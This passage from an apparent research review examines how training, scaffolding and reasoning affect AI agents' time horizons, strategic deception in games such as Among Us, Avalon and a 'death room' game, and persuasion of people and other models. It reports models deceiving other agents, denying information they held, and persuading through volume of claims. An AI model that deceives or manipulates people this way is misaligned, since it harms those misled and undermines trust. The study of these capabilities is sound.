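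Researchers cannot simply add the gains from training and scaffolding, because both can give a model the same information. AlfWorld returns "Nothing happens" after every invalid action, so training there probably teaches a model, in part, which actions are valid. A scaffold could provide the same information by listing the valid actions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untrained model scores 25% without the list and 60% with it, and a trained model scores 90% and 92%. Training adds 65 points without the list and 32 with it, while the list adds 35 points before training and two afterwards. Researchers need all four scores to separate the two contributions.

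Training can also make a model dependent on its scaffold, as happened with the list in BabyAI. A developer who tests such an agent in an unfamiliar scaffold would underestimate its capabilities, and an outsider who restored the familiar scaffold could greatly improve its performance without further training.

### Time horizons in software

METR measures the combined effect of training and scaffolding. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks, runs an agent six times on each, and fits a curve to the results:

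*P*(success) = σ(*a*(log *h* − log *t*)),

where *t* is the time a human needs, *h* the horizon and *a* the steepness of the curve. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. For each model, METR chooses a suitable scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, so growth in the horizon includes improvements in scaffolds as well as in weights.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives time horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November 2026 it published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*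 by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon of frontier models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

That doubling time equals tenfold growth a year. The post *METR Time Horizons* had already found this rate in early 2026, up from about threefold annual growth before 2024. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

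The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two and 30 minutes of human time. A tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. A model whose horizon rises sharply within the two-to-30-minute range may appear to have made an elicitation jump when its ability has grown only modestly.

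### Work that is harder to check

METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains but at very different levels, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. If two kinds of work have horizons a hundredfold apart and both double every 3.6 months, the shorter is about two years behind. The same improvement in planning could then pass a threshold for software long before it passed one for other work.

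METR also tested models' judgment for its November update. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that every model a year earlier was "clearly below the bar" on designing evaluations, while Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". Kapoor and colleagues' claim of a growing chasm lacked this kind of comparison over time, which suggests that ability on open-ended work is rising too, from a low level. METR had only a few such tasks, so it cannot yet estimate how fast.

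Results from real workplaces suggest a large gap between how models score on benchmarks and how well they do real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, although two of them had the highest scores on Epoch AI's capability index. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons at 80% reliability and finds that those extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's.

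METR times contractors who are new to the task, and they take longer than an employee who knows the project. That could explain part of the 33-fold gap, but probably not most of it. METR's agents also did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that it may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

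### Whether spending reveals poor transfer

In an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on reinforcement-learning environments in the following year. Such spending is Burnham's main evidence for a contingent world, and the 8% transfer in Xi and colleagues' experiment also supports his view.

But good transfer can also be a reason to buy more training environments. Suppose an environment costs $1 million and the improvement on its target task is worth $500,000. Without transfer, it isn't worth buying. If it also improves each of 20 other tasks by a tenth as much, or $50,000, its total value is $1.5 million, and the developer buys it. Pretraining is a precedent, since training on a very wide range of text produced broader abilities than training on any one kind. Barber and Denain quote the researcher Andrej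 Karpathy as saying that models develop reasoning strategies by themselves when they train on many checkable tasks in different environments.

Total spending is therefore weak evidence either way, and what developers buy is more informative. Buying close copies of particular office programs suggests that they expect little transfer, while buying a varied collection of puzzles, games and tools suggests that they expect a lot. Burnham's point about environments built for particular industries suggests that developers expect little transfer, although they may also want the products they sell to be highly reliable, whatever else the training improves. Researchers could learn more from an experiment that holds the total amount of training fixed, varies the number of environments from one to several hundred, and tests each model on tasks unlike any of those environments.

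Heavy spending also doesn't necessarily produce a sudden jump. A post on Redwood Research's blog argues that AI companies constantly move effort toward whatever works best, so the existing trend already includes gains from better environments. Progress would exceed the trend if good environments had contributed little so far and turned out to be much better than the companies' other options, but the author sees little public evidence for this.

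## Strategy and deception in games, with and without reasoning

Winning a game with hidden roles or hidden cards can require a model to plan, work out what its opponents know, and mislead them. Agents that shop online or do household chores also have to plan, but they have no opponents. Researchers can replay the same game with the same model and change only how long it thinks, so games are a good way to test whether longer thinking improves all three abilities together.

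*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a 1983 argument by the psychologist Heinz Wimmer and a colleague that deception depends on the other two skills, because a deceiver must treat somebody else's false belief as a step in a plan. GPT-4 could carry out deception strategies, while an older GPT-3 model failed even in simple scenarios. It is still unclear whether size, data or preference training explains the difference.

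### Ratings built from wins

In the game Among Us, a few impostors hide among a larger crew. Crewmates win by finishing their tasks or voting out every impostor. Impostors kill crewmates, pretend to do tasks, and defend themselves in meetings where players talk and vote on whom to eject. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, ran 2,054 games of a text version with 18 models, each game with five crewmates and two impostors. They gave the models the rules but did not advise them to lie.

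They then borrowed the rating system from chess. An impostor with rating *R*ᵢ, facing a crew with average rating *R*_c, has an expected chance of winning of

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_c − *R*ᵢ)/400)),

and after the game its rating changes by 32(*S* − *E*), where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An impostor rated 1,700 should beat a crew that averages 1,500 about 76% of the time, so a win adds 8 points and a loss costs 24. Results as an impostor give a model's deception rating, and results as a crewmate give its detection rating.

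Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher deception ratings than other models. Smaller models without reasoning training detected deception about as well as the frontier models did. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso reported the "surprising impression" that frontier progress was improving deception but not detection.

The design probably exaggerates this difference. The games mixed models at random, so a model was typically one of two impostors but only one of five crewmates. Its skill therefore affected the result less when it played as a crewmate, which would make detection ratings more similar even if models differed as much in detecting as in deceiving. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having one model play a whole side in a Minecraft version of the game. Across 12 models and 1,152 games, models that won more often as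 impostors also tended to win more often as crewmates, with a correlation of +0.71 between the two win rates.

A deeper problem is that an impostor can win without deceiving anybody, for instance by surviving until time runs out. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) presents a benchmark covering 21 models and more than 8,700 games. It asks players about their beliefs at fixed points in each meeting and scores detection and deception from the answers. Crewmate ratings based on wins correlated at +0.81 with skill at detecting impostors, but impostor ratings correlated at only +0.22 with skill at deceiving, compared with +0.47 for survival.

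The link may be weak partly because the models differed so little. Deception scores were close to zero in several model families, which limits how strongly they can correlate with any other measure. Still, among the open models, larger ones were better at detection but not at deception, which is roughly the reverse of the 2025 conclusion.

Ahn and colleagues' games also suggest that lying in meetings matters less to winning than the term "deception rating" implies. In 192 of these games, timing a kill to avoid witnesses and fleeing afterwards correlated with winning (+0.43 and +0.41), while inventing an alibi did not (−0.02). A deception rating is better read as measuring impostor play, which includes moving, hiding and killing as well as lying.

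### Card games that nobody has played before

Models have read a lot about poker and chess, so a good result in a famous game may come from memory. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that invents two-player betting games with hidden cards. They sampled 12,351 random designs, kept 2,000 that passed checks for playability and balance, and chose 50 that differed from one another as much as possible. One of these games has an eight-card deck, lets players risk a chip to peek at an opponent's card, and adds a round of "Press, Hold, or Bluff" if either player holds a pair.

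Twelve models played 40,412 matches, each a single deal. In every pairing, each model played both seats. The researchers then estimated each model's strength *α* from

*y* = *α*ᵢ − *α*ⱼ + *ε*,

where *y* is the number of chips model *i* gains minus the number model *j* gains, and *ε* is luck. GPT-6 Astra came first at +0.72 and Llama 3.3 70B last at −2.56, so Astra should finish a game about 3.3 chips ahead of Llama. Several of the top models were too close to separate.

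Models that did well in these games also tended to do well in new ones. The team built six new games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation, and had ten of the models play them. Strength in the new games had a rank correlation of +0.95 with strength in the original 50. The correlation was still +0.90 after the researchers controlled for LMArena, a chatbot leaderboard based on people's votes, although the 95% confidence interval ran from +0.34 to +1.00. This suggests a strategic ability that a general ranking misses and that is narrower than the general factor in benchmark scores. However, LMArena is a fairly weak control because people vote partly on style, and a test of mathematics or abstract reasoning might have explained more of the correlation.

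The ability seems to consist mostly of planning. For 27 of the games, the researchers could compute an equilibrium, a way of playing that no opponent can beat on average. Five frontier models broke even against it. Equilibrium play does not depend on the opponent, so a model can do nearly as well as possible in these games without inferring anything about its opponent.

Shadarevian and colleagues also had a language model score 9,778 passages of reasoning. Deeper planning was associated with larger winnings in the games where the best action depends most on later play, and reasoning about hidden cards helped most in the games where private information matters most. Reasoning about the opponent showed no such benefit. But models won about 0.7 chips more per game when the researchers printed the opponent's strategy in the rulebook than when they played against the same strategy without being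 told it. The models may have had too little evidence to infer the strategy themselves, because a single deal reveals few of an opponent's choices.

### More thinking in the same model

To isolate the effect of thinking, Shadarevian and colleagues ran four models at low and high effort, against the same opponents and on identical deals. All four won more chips at high effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained the most, 0.53 chips per game, and this was the only statistically significant gain. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the least, 0.06. The test had 260 pairs of results across the four models, too few to detect small effects in each one. If thinking made no difference, all four models would still show a gain about one time in 16.

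Avalon tests deception more directly. Two evil players hide among three good ones, and the group sends small teams on missions. An evil team member can secretly make a mission fail, and evil wins if three missions fail. If three missions succeed, evil can still win by naming Merlin, a good player who knows who is evil. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), agents based on GPT-5.1 played six games at each of three effort levels, thinking for an average of 7.5 seconds per decision at low effort, 37.5 at medium and 107 at high.

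Evil players sometimes let an early mission succeed to earn trust that they can exploit later. They did this in none of the six low-effort games, five of the six medium-effort games and four of the six high-effort games. Ellawela's main comparison is between 75% for medium and high effort combined and 36% for low effort, but the 36% comes from 76 games in other datasets. Low-effort players could evidently use this tactic too. If their true rate was 36%, there would be about a 7% chance of not seeing it in any of six games.

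The games at each level are also not independent, because players remembered earlier games and a trick that worked once could spread. Correct guesses about Merlin rose from 67% to 75% to 100%, but with only three or four attempts per level, that is a difference of one success. The result is therefore tentative evidence of planned deception, but almost no evidence about how well players read each other.

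In Ahn and colleagues' version of Among Us, more reasoning made GPT-5-mini much worse at playing the impostor. In one set-up, it had won 58% of its games in that role. With its reasoning effort raised to high, it won only 21% of 24 games against the same 12 crewmate models. Only two of its five wins involved any kills, and the other three came from reaching the time limit. In its written plans, it repeatedly put off killing until nobody could see, which gave the crew time to finish its tasks.

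The fall is statistically significant, though it concerns one model in one set-up. It is also consistent with the Avalon result. In both games, extra thinking seems to have led the deceiver to choose a more patient strategy. That helps in Avalon, where an evil player can lose a mission and still win, but hurts in Among Us, where the crew is working against the clock.

### Rewarding wins, reading and influence

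If deception and mind-reading share a faculty, rewarding a model for winning should improve both. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained small open models this way in six games. The model in training played one character, fixed models played the rest, and the reward was 1 if its side won and 0 otherwise. The gains were unstable. In Werewolf, where villagers try to vote out hidden wolves, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 and ended at 0.38. In Avalon, the average reward rose only from about 0.23 to 0.39.

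As in other long tasks, a single reward at the end gives little information about which guess or message helped. Avalon's Assassin, the evil player who guesses which player is Merlin, is an exception. When Zhang and colleagues kept the model in one role, only the Assassin improved clearly and steadily, because much of its reward depends on one inference. As it improved, its replies became shorter, and it learned to say little during the missions and save its effort for the final guess. At least this kind of inference about other players did not need longer replies.

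Rewarding the inference itself worked much better. The model read part of an Avalon game, said which side each player was on, and was rewarded for accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from about 0.55 to 0.78. The starting score was poor, since calling everyone good would score 0.60 in a game with three good players and two evil ones. Some of the gain could therefore come from learning how many evil players to expect.

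That cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy improved more when there was more evidence. In one run, accuracy after the first mission rose from 0.58 to 0.71, and accuracy after the third rose from 0.41 to 0.80. Three other models improved less, by 0.06 to 0.11.

Learning to influence other players required a separate reward. In one task, the other players voted on a proposed team, read a message from the model in training, and voted again. The reward depended on whether the final result matched the model's goal and on how far the votes had moved towards it. All five models improved, by 11 to 21 percentage points. In a harder task, the model had to choose an innocent player and draw votes towards that player and away from a wolf. Gains ranged from 2 points for Qwen3-4B to 29 for DeepSeek-7B. All the voters were language models, so these results don't show that the same messages would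 persuade people.

Prompts that asked for a single skill also differed in their effects. Zhang and colleagues told the villagers in Werewolf to write down their beliefs about hidden roles, plan how to influence the other players, or do both. The table gives the villagers' win rates in percent.

| Model | Neither | Reading only | Influence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24 | 32 | 33 | 37 |
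| Qwen3-4B | 21 | 30 | 12 | 34 |
| GLM-4-9B | 19 | 21 | 21.5 | 22 |

The differences for GLM-4-9B are small enough to be chance. The drop for Qwen3-4B makes sense if the model was pushing the group towards the wrong suspect. A model can become more influential without getting better at reading other players, and its influence then hurts its own side.

Zhang and colleagues also rewarded both skills together in complete games. In six-player Werewolf, the trained side's win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100%, its reading score from 0.05 to 0.70, and its influence score from 0.10 to above 0.60. The policy trained for a nine-player game won 72% to 96% of its games against nine other models. This shows that one round of training can raise both skills, but it is not evidence of a shared faculty, because the training rewarded each skill. The trained model also controlled every player on its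 side, so some of the players it influenced were copies of itself.

A smaller experiment by Ahn and colleagues supports the separation. They fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model to play a crewmate, using records of games the crew had won. Its win rate at least doubled against each of three impostor models, mostly because it finished its tasks. The share of impostors the crew ejected fell against one of these models and stayed level against another. Fine-tuning on a sixth as many examples, all correct votes against impostors, made the crew's ejections more accurate against all three. Each figure comes from only 16 games.

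### Willingness to deceive

Among Us assigns impostors their role. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models deceive without being assigned a deceptive role. Four agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, worth two points to an agent alone or one point each to two who share. The fourth is a "death room", where an agent loses a point. One agent knows which room is deadly, and the others don't know that anyone knows. The agents can talk for 35 seconds before voting opens.

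The eight frontier models, with 49 runs each, differed widely in how often they deceived in the informed role. GPT-5.6 Terra deceived in 6% of runs, while Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 deceived in every run. The overall rate was 73%. Willingness to deceive did not fall as capability rose. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in Terra's family, deceived in 90% of runs.

Casey and colleagues define deception broadly, and Grok's deception mostly consisted of keeping quiet or going along with a plan that put another agent in the deadly room. Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 usually went further and proposed the deadly room to another agent. Only one of the 392 runs was classified under false statements about a room or about what the agent knew. The instructions also set a high score as each agent's goal and describe the informed agent's knowledge as secret, so concealment looks like part of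 the rules.

These rates are weak evidence of skill. The informed agent got a food room to itself in 91% of runs, and this rate hardly varied with its behavior. A plain warning did not reliably save the other agents, because they often doubted it. At least one of them entered the deadly room in 81% of runs with full disclosure and 95% of the other runs.

A small change to the prompt made some models much less willing to deceive. When Casey and colleagues told all the agents that one unnamed player knew which room was deadly, Sol's rate of deception fell from 90% to zero and Opus 5's from 100% to 18%. Fable 5 and Grok still deceived at high rates, and Grok now often denied having the information when another player asked. Sol was still as able to deceive as before, so its score on a single version of the game would be a poor measure of its ability.

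Making a model less willing to deceive can also make it lose at Among Us. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an experiment that steered the activations of two impostors, both Llama 3.3 70B, towards honesty and left the crew unsteered. The impostors' win rate fell from 51% to 5% with one steering method and to 20% with another, with no measurable loss of capability. The effect depends heavily on the steering direction, since Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had earlier steered the same model with other features and seen either no change or hallucinations.

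A poor record as an impostor can mean low skill or low willingness to deceive. In *QUACK* (2026), which uses a similar game, Claude Opus 4.7 won 13.3% of its games as an impostor and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 32.2%, but we can't tell from the win rates alone which explanation applies. A general honesty test may not help either, because a model that refuses to lie to a user may still be willing to lie as a character in a game. Ahn and colleagues tested their 12 models on a benchmark that pressures them to state falsehoods, and honesty scores barely predicted impostor wins (a correlation of −0.16, well within chance).

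### Which skills move together

Ahn and colleagues' changes to the scaffold come closest to releasing planning and deception together. In one version, the impostor chose each step as it came. In the other, it first wrote a long-term strategy and then chose steps to fit it. The strategic version produced substantially more false accusations, invented patterns and stories agreed between the two impostors. It also won about 9 percentage points more often, although a difference that large could be chance (*p* ≈ 0.10). Although the change did not concern lying itself, models that planned further ahead lied more because lying is part of a good plan for an impostor.

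The ability to read other players did not improve as easily. In the same experiments, a simple record of recent events did slightly better than a memory that tracked what the agent believed about each player. In *SocialGrid* (2026), another test with hidden adversaries, 62.8% of crewmates' votes relied on superficial cues such as "erratic movement", which did little for accuracy. Zhang and colleagues improved agents' ability to read others a good deal, but they did so by rewarding correct inferences directly or, for the Assassin, by rewarding a win that depended on a correct inference.

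Uneven release of several capabilities fits these results better than release of a single faculty. Planning can lead to deception if the model is willing to deceive, and deception could then follow very soon, because a sentence in the prompt can change that willingness. Skill at reading others can lag behind both, which limits how well the model deceives opponents it must first understand.

Games between copies of one model could hide an exception to this pattern. If a new method made a model equally better at lying and at spotting lies, its impostors would face a better crew and might win no more often than before. The gain would show up against fixed opponents, which both Shadarevian's and Ahn's teams used when they varied reasoning effort. Ellawela varied effort for whole games, so an equal improvement in the players being lied to could have offset any improvement in the liars.

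## Persuasion and how far it follows the other capabilities

Training can teach a model to steer votes in a game of Werewolf, but the other voters are also language models. Although experiments on people cost far more, several research groups have now run very large ones. Their results make it possible to express gains in persuasion as equivalent increases in pretraining compute, as Davidson and colleagues did for other skills.

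### Scale against post-training

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed politics with one of 19 models, covering 707 issues. Each participant answered three questions about one issue, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation of two to ten rounds. The models moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points relative to a control group.

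To isolate the effect of scale, the team gave a range of open base models the same training for conversation. Among these "chat-tuned" models, each tenfold increase in pretraining compute raised persuasion by 1.83 points (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). The increase was 1.59 points across all models, but only 0.32 (95% interval −1.18 to 1.85) among models that commercial developers had post-trained in their own ways, so scale did not reliably predict persuasion in that group.

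Post-training could matter more for persuasion than a large increase in scale. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two differed only in post-training. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5, which probably took more than five times as much compute. OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed, but neither version of GPT-4o is a reasoning model, so persuasiveness rose sharply without a switch to long reasoning.

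Hackenburg and colleagues then tried two methods of making models more persuasive. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. The second used a reward model, a copy of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations with known outcomes to predict from an unfinished conversation how far the person's opinion would move. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The team calls this second method post-training, but it doesn't change the persuading model's weights, so this report treats it as a scaffold that uses extra inference-time compute.

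The reward model added 2.32 points to the open Llama models, while fine-tuning added 0.26, which could be chance. The reward model raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August version of GPT-4o.

### The gain in pretraining compute

To express each gain in orders of magnitude of compute, we divide it by the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds. The table uses the chat-tuned slope for open models and the overall slope for everything else.

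| Change | Points gained | Points per tenfold compute | Orders of magnitude | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.50 | 1.59 | 2.2 | About 160 |
| Prompt that asks for facts and evidence | 2.29 | 1.59 | 1.4 | About 28 |
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 | 1.83 | 1.3 | About 19 |
| Reward model, developers' models | 0.63 | 1.59 | 0.4 | About 2.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, open models | 0.26 | 1.83 | 0.1 | About 1.4 |

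These figures are rough, especially the one for GPT-4o. The uncertainty in the overall slope alone puts that figure anywhere from 44-fold to about 1,900-fold. GPT-4o is also a developer-trained model, and the slope for that group, 0.32, would equate 3.50 points with an absurd eleven orders of magnitude of compute. That slope could also be zero or negative, in which case no amount of extra pretraining would reliably have produced the same gain. The compute figures for closed models are themselves estimates.

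The 19-fold estimate for the open models is more reliable because their post-training was uniform. It can be checked by comparing the August version of GPT-4o with the small Llama model that matched it. GPT-4o took about 51 times as much effective compute, which is higher than the estimate but of a similar order, and the two models' different post-training could easily explain the gap. Both figures exceed Epoch AI's central estimate of a tenfold gain from reasoning training on ordinary benchmarks.

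The reward model helped developers' own models much less. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write replies that vary less, so the reward model has less to choose from. Commercial post-training may also have already brought out much of their persuasive ability.

### A study with the opposite result

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found that supervised fine-tuning made a model more persuasive but preference training did not. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters in three stages and had 835 people in the United States read texts on ten political questions. The first stage trained the model on conspiracy websites, mainly to stop it from refusing to write persuasively. The second fine-tuned it on a collection of arguments, and the third used a variant of direct preference optimization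 on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments for the same claim. The second stage increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations, and the third by a further 0.03.

Different starting points probably explain most of the disagreement about fine-tuning. The models in the 2025 experiments could already hold a conversation and argue a case on request. Dalmiere's model had last been trained to write like a conspiracy website, so there was far more for examples of ordinary arguments to correct. Some of its gain may be similar to the gain from fixing a bad prompt format.

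The two preference methods have little in common beyond comparing answers. Dalmiere's pairs came from the same arguments the model had just learned from, so they contained little new information. The 2025 reward model learned from tens of thousands of conversations and could influence every reply, while Dalmiere's readers saw a fixed text, so the method had only one chance to help. Dalmiere's experiment was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. With about 175 people in each group, the result is consistent with a true effect of up to roughly 0.24 standard deviations.

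Dalmiere's study also warrants caution because the team did not preregister it and its set-up seems to have made persuasion harder to detect. In the study, GPT-4 texts personalized for each reader moved opinion no more than neutral texts did, whereas a single 200-word message from GPT-4o shifted opinion by about 7 points in the 2025 experiments. GPT-4 is an older model, which may explain part of the difference.

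### Planning or volume of information

If persuasion depends on planning, a model has to work out what a person believes and choose its arguments accordingly. Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign of this. Giving the model information about the person added only 0.43 points of persuasion. Telling it to draw out the person's views first worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive, and telling it to use facts and evidence worked best. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between experimental conditions.

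The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, even though the share of its claims rated accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. The false claims do not seem to explain why it persuaded more people, since telling a large Llama model to invent information did not make it detectably more persuasive.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set several frontier models against 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the models still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then practised with a coaching tool that let them argue with the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but a gap of 4.1 points remained.

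The team also limited the AI to message lengths and delays similar to the debaters'. Normally it replied in under a second with about 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under these limits, the estimated difference in persuasion between the AI and the coached debaters was zero (95% interval −1.7 to +1.6 points), and the AI's claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all human and AI conditions, the logarithm of the number of claims strongly predicted persuasion (*R*² = 0.89).

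This is strong evidence that volume gives AI its lead over experts, but the number of claims can't fully explain it. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies that they made four or five per conversation after coaching. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and persuaded no better, so the debaters persuaded more per claim. The AI also needed considerable skill to tie with them at 55 words a reply. Because the limits changed length and delay together, the experiment does not show which mattered more.

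Prompting for facts and evidence does not make every model more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reused a 2025 prompt that asks for them. The prompt made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4 but reduced GPT-4.1's effect on the share of people taking its side from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* has the most direct test of planning. A persuader has to get a target to choose one of three policies by revealing some facts about the policies and withholding others. In the hidden version, the persuader must first ask what the target knows and values. In the revealed version, the persuader has this information from the start. The table gives success rates in percent.

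| Target | Version | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that reasons strictly from the facts | Hidden | 6 | 29 |
| | Revealed | 65 | 22 |
| People playing an assigned role | Hidden | 51 | 34 |
| | Revealed | 66 | 35 |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43 | 37 |
| | Revealed | 94 | 54 |

Against the program, o3 revealed too much and asked too little. In the hidden version, it revealed 5.3 facts per game, while humans revealed 2.5. This failed because the program prefers a third policy once it learns everything. The same approach worked better on people. When people played a role, o3 asked less than one question every two games and still won half the time, partly because people volunteer what they want. The difference between o3 and human persuaders in the hidden versions with people could be chance, and some cells contain as few as 18 games. Even so, o3's persuasiveness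 probably did not come from skill at planning around other minds.

Newer models may plan better. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), a model had to instill particular beliefs in other agents through a series of actions, without arguing with them. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks, more than human participants did. These tasks differ from the ones o3 was given, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5 would succeed where o3 failed. If it would, planning caught up after persuasion was already strong.

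### Reasoning models and people

None of these experiments compared the same model with thinking on and off in conversation with people, which would be the cleanest test of whether a jump in reasoning ability makes a model more persuasive. The indirect evidence suggests a small effect at most.

In their first experiment, run in August 2025 with 12,988 participants, Chen and colleagues found that Grok 4, a reasoning model, was about as persuasive as GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering. Grok 4 had scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, about twice o3's score. On immigration, Grok 4 raised support for its side by 18.8 percentage points and GPT-4.1 by 19.0. On the minimum wage, the figures were 12.7 and 11.7. Claude Sonnet 4 was more persuasive than either model on both issues. In a second experiment with newer models, Claude again came first and Grok 4 came last.

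Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive, although the ranking of models in their own experiment does not follow reasoning scores. They point out that their models outdid real campaign advertisements, whereas an older model in a similar study had only matched them. But developers changed almost everything between the older model and the newer ones, so the comparison can't show which change was responsible.

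General capability may matter for persuasion mostly up to a fairly low level. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) describes an earlier large experiment on people in which bigger models were more persuasive, but most of their advantage disappeared after the researchers adjusted for basics such as staying on topic. If that is right, reasoning training should do little to make a model more persuasive if it already writes coherently.

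### Reasoning and the persuasion of other models

*Reasoning or Rambling?* measured how often one model persuaded another to give up a correct answer for a wrong one, with thinking switched on and off. Thinking did not reliably produce better arguments. When the persuader thought first but kept its thinking private, its success rate changed by −8.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −2.4 for Qwen3-32B and +1.7 for Hunyuan-7B.

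Attaching the thinking to the argument raised success by 21 points on average, but length explains much of this. In one comparison, the success rate rose from 46.3% to 65.8% with the real thinking attached, to 62.3% with meaningless padding of the same length, and to 70.9% with one conclusion repeated. Few people would find pages of padding convincing, so this gain is weak evidence about persuading humans.

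Thinking had a more consistent effect on the listener than on the persuader. Models that thought before answering were harder to talk out of a correct answer, by 3.4 points when the persuader's thinking was private and 10.4 points when it was visible. A test that upgrades both the persuader and the listener could therefore hide a gain, as with games between copies of one model.

Longer thinking also gives mixed results when models only read persuasive conversations. In *PerSo* (2026), it helped Qwen-3.5 models recognize emotions but lowered the largest model's accuracy about beliefs from 80.5% to 79.0% and a mid-sized model's accuracy about intentions from 73.75% to 66.5%.

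Training aimed at persuasion works much more consistently. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) rewarded a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for changing another model's stated opinion. The trained model became about as persuasive as much larger models, and the improvement carried over to listeners it had not trained against. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), a persuader trained against Qwen3-14B won acceptance from that model (52% of the time), GPT-5.6 Luna (75%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (45%). It beat every persuader that was only prompted.

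Cheng and You also found that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model without persuasion training, was one of the strongest persuaders. This is some evidence for a link between reasoning and persuasion, but R1 was also one of the most capable models in the comparison, and the experiment did not test its base model with different post-training.

How closely persuasion follows capability also depends on the test. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine automated tests on fifteen models, and seven models came first on at least one. The average rank correlation between the eight reliable tests was only 0.25. Scores on five of the eight correlated with general capability, at 0.58 to 0.90. Most of those five measured honest argument, while scores on tests of manipulation mostly did not follow capability.

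Refusals explain part of that difference. In a test that asks for arguments for a false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol got a low score because it corrected the claim in 64% of its answers instead of defending it. When it argued as asked, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63%. The low score mostly reflected its propensity to correct the claim rather than its ability to argue for it, so the score is a poor guide to how far off manipulation is.

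### Whether persuasion needs its own training

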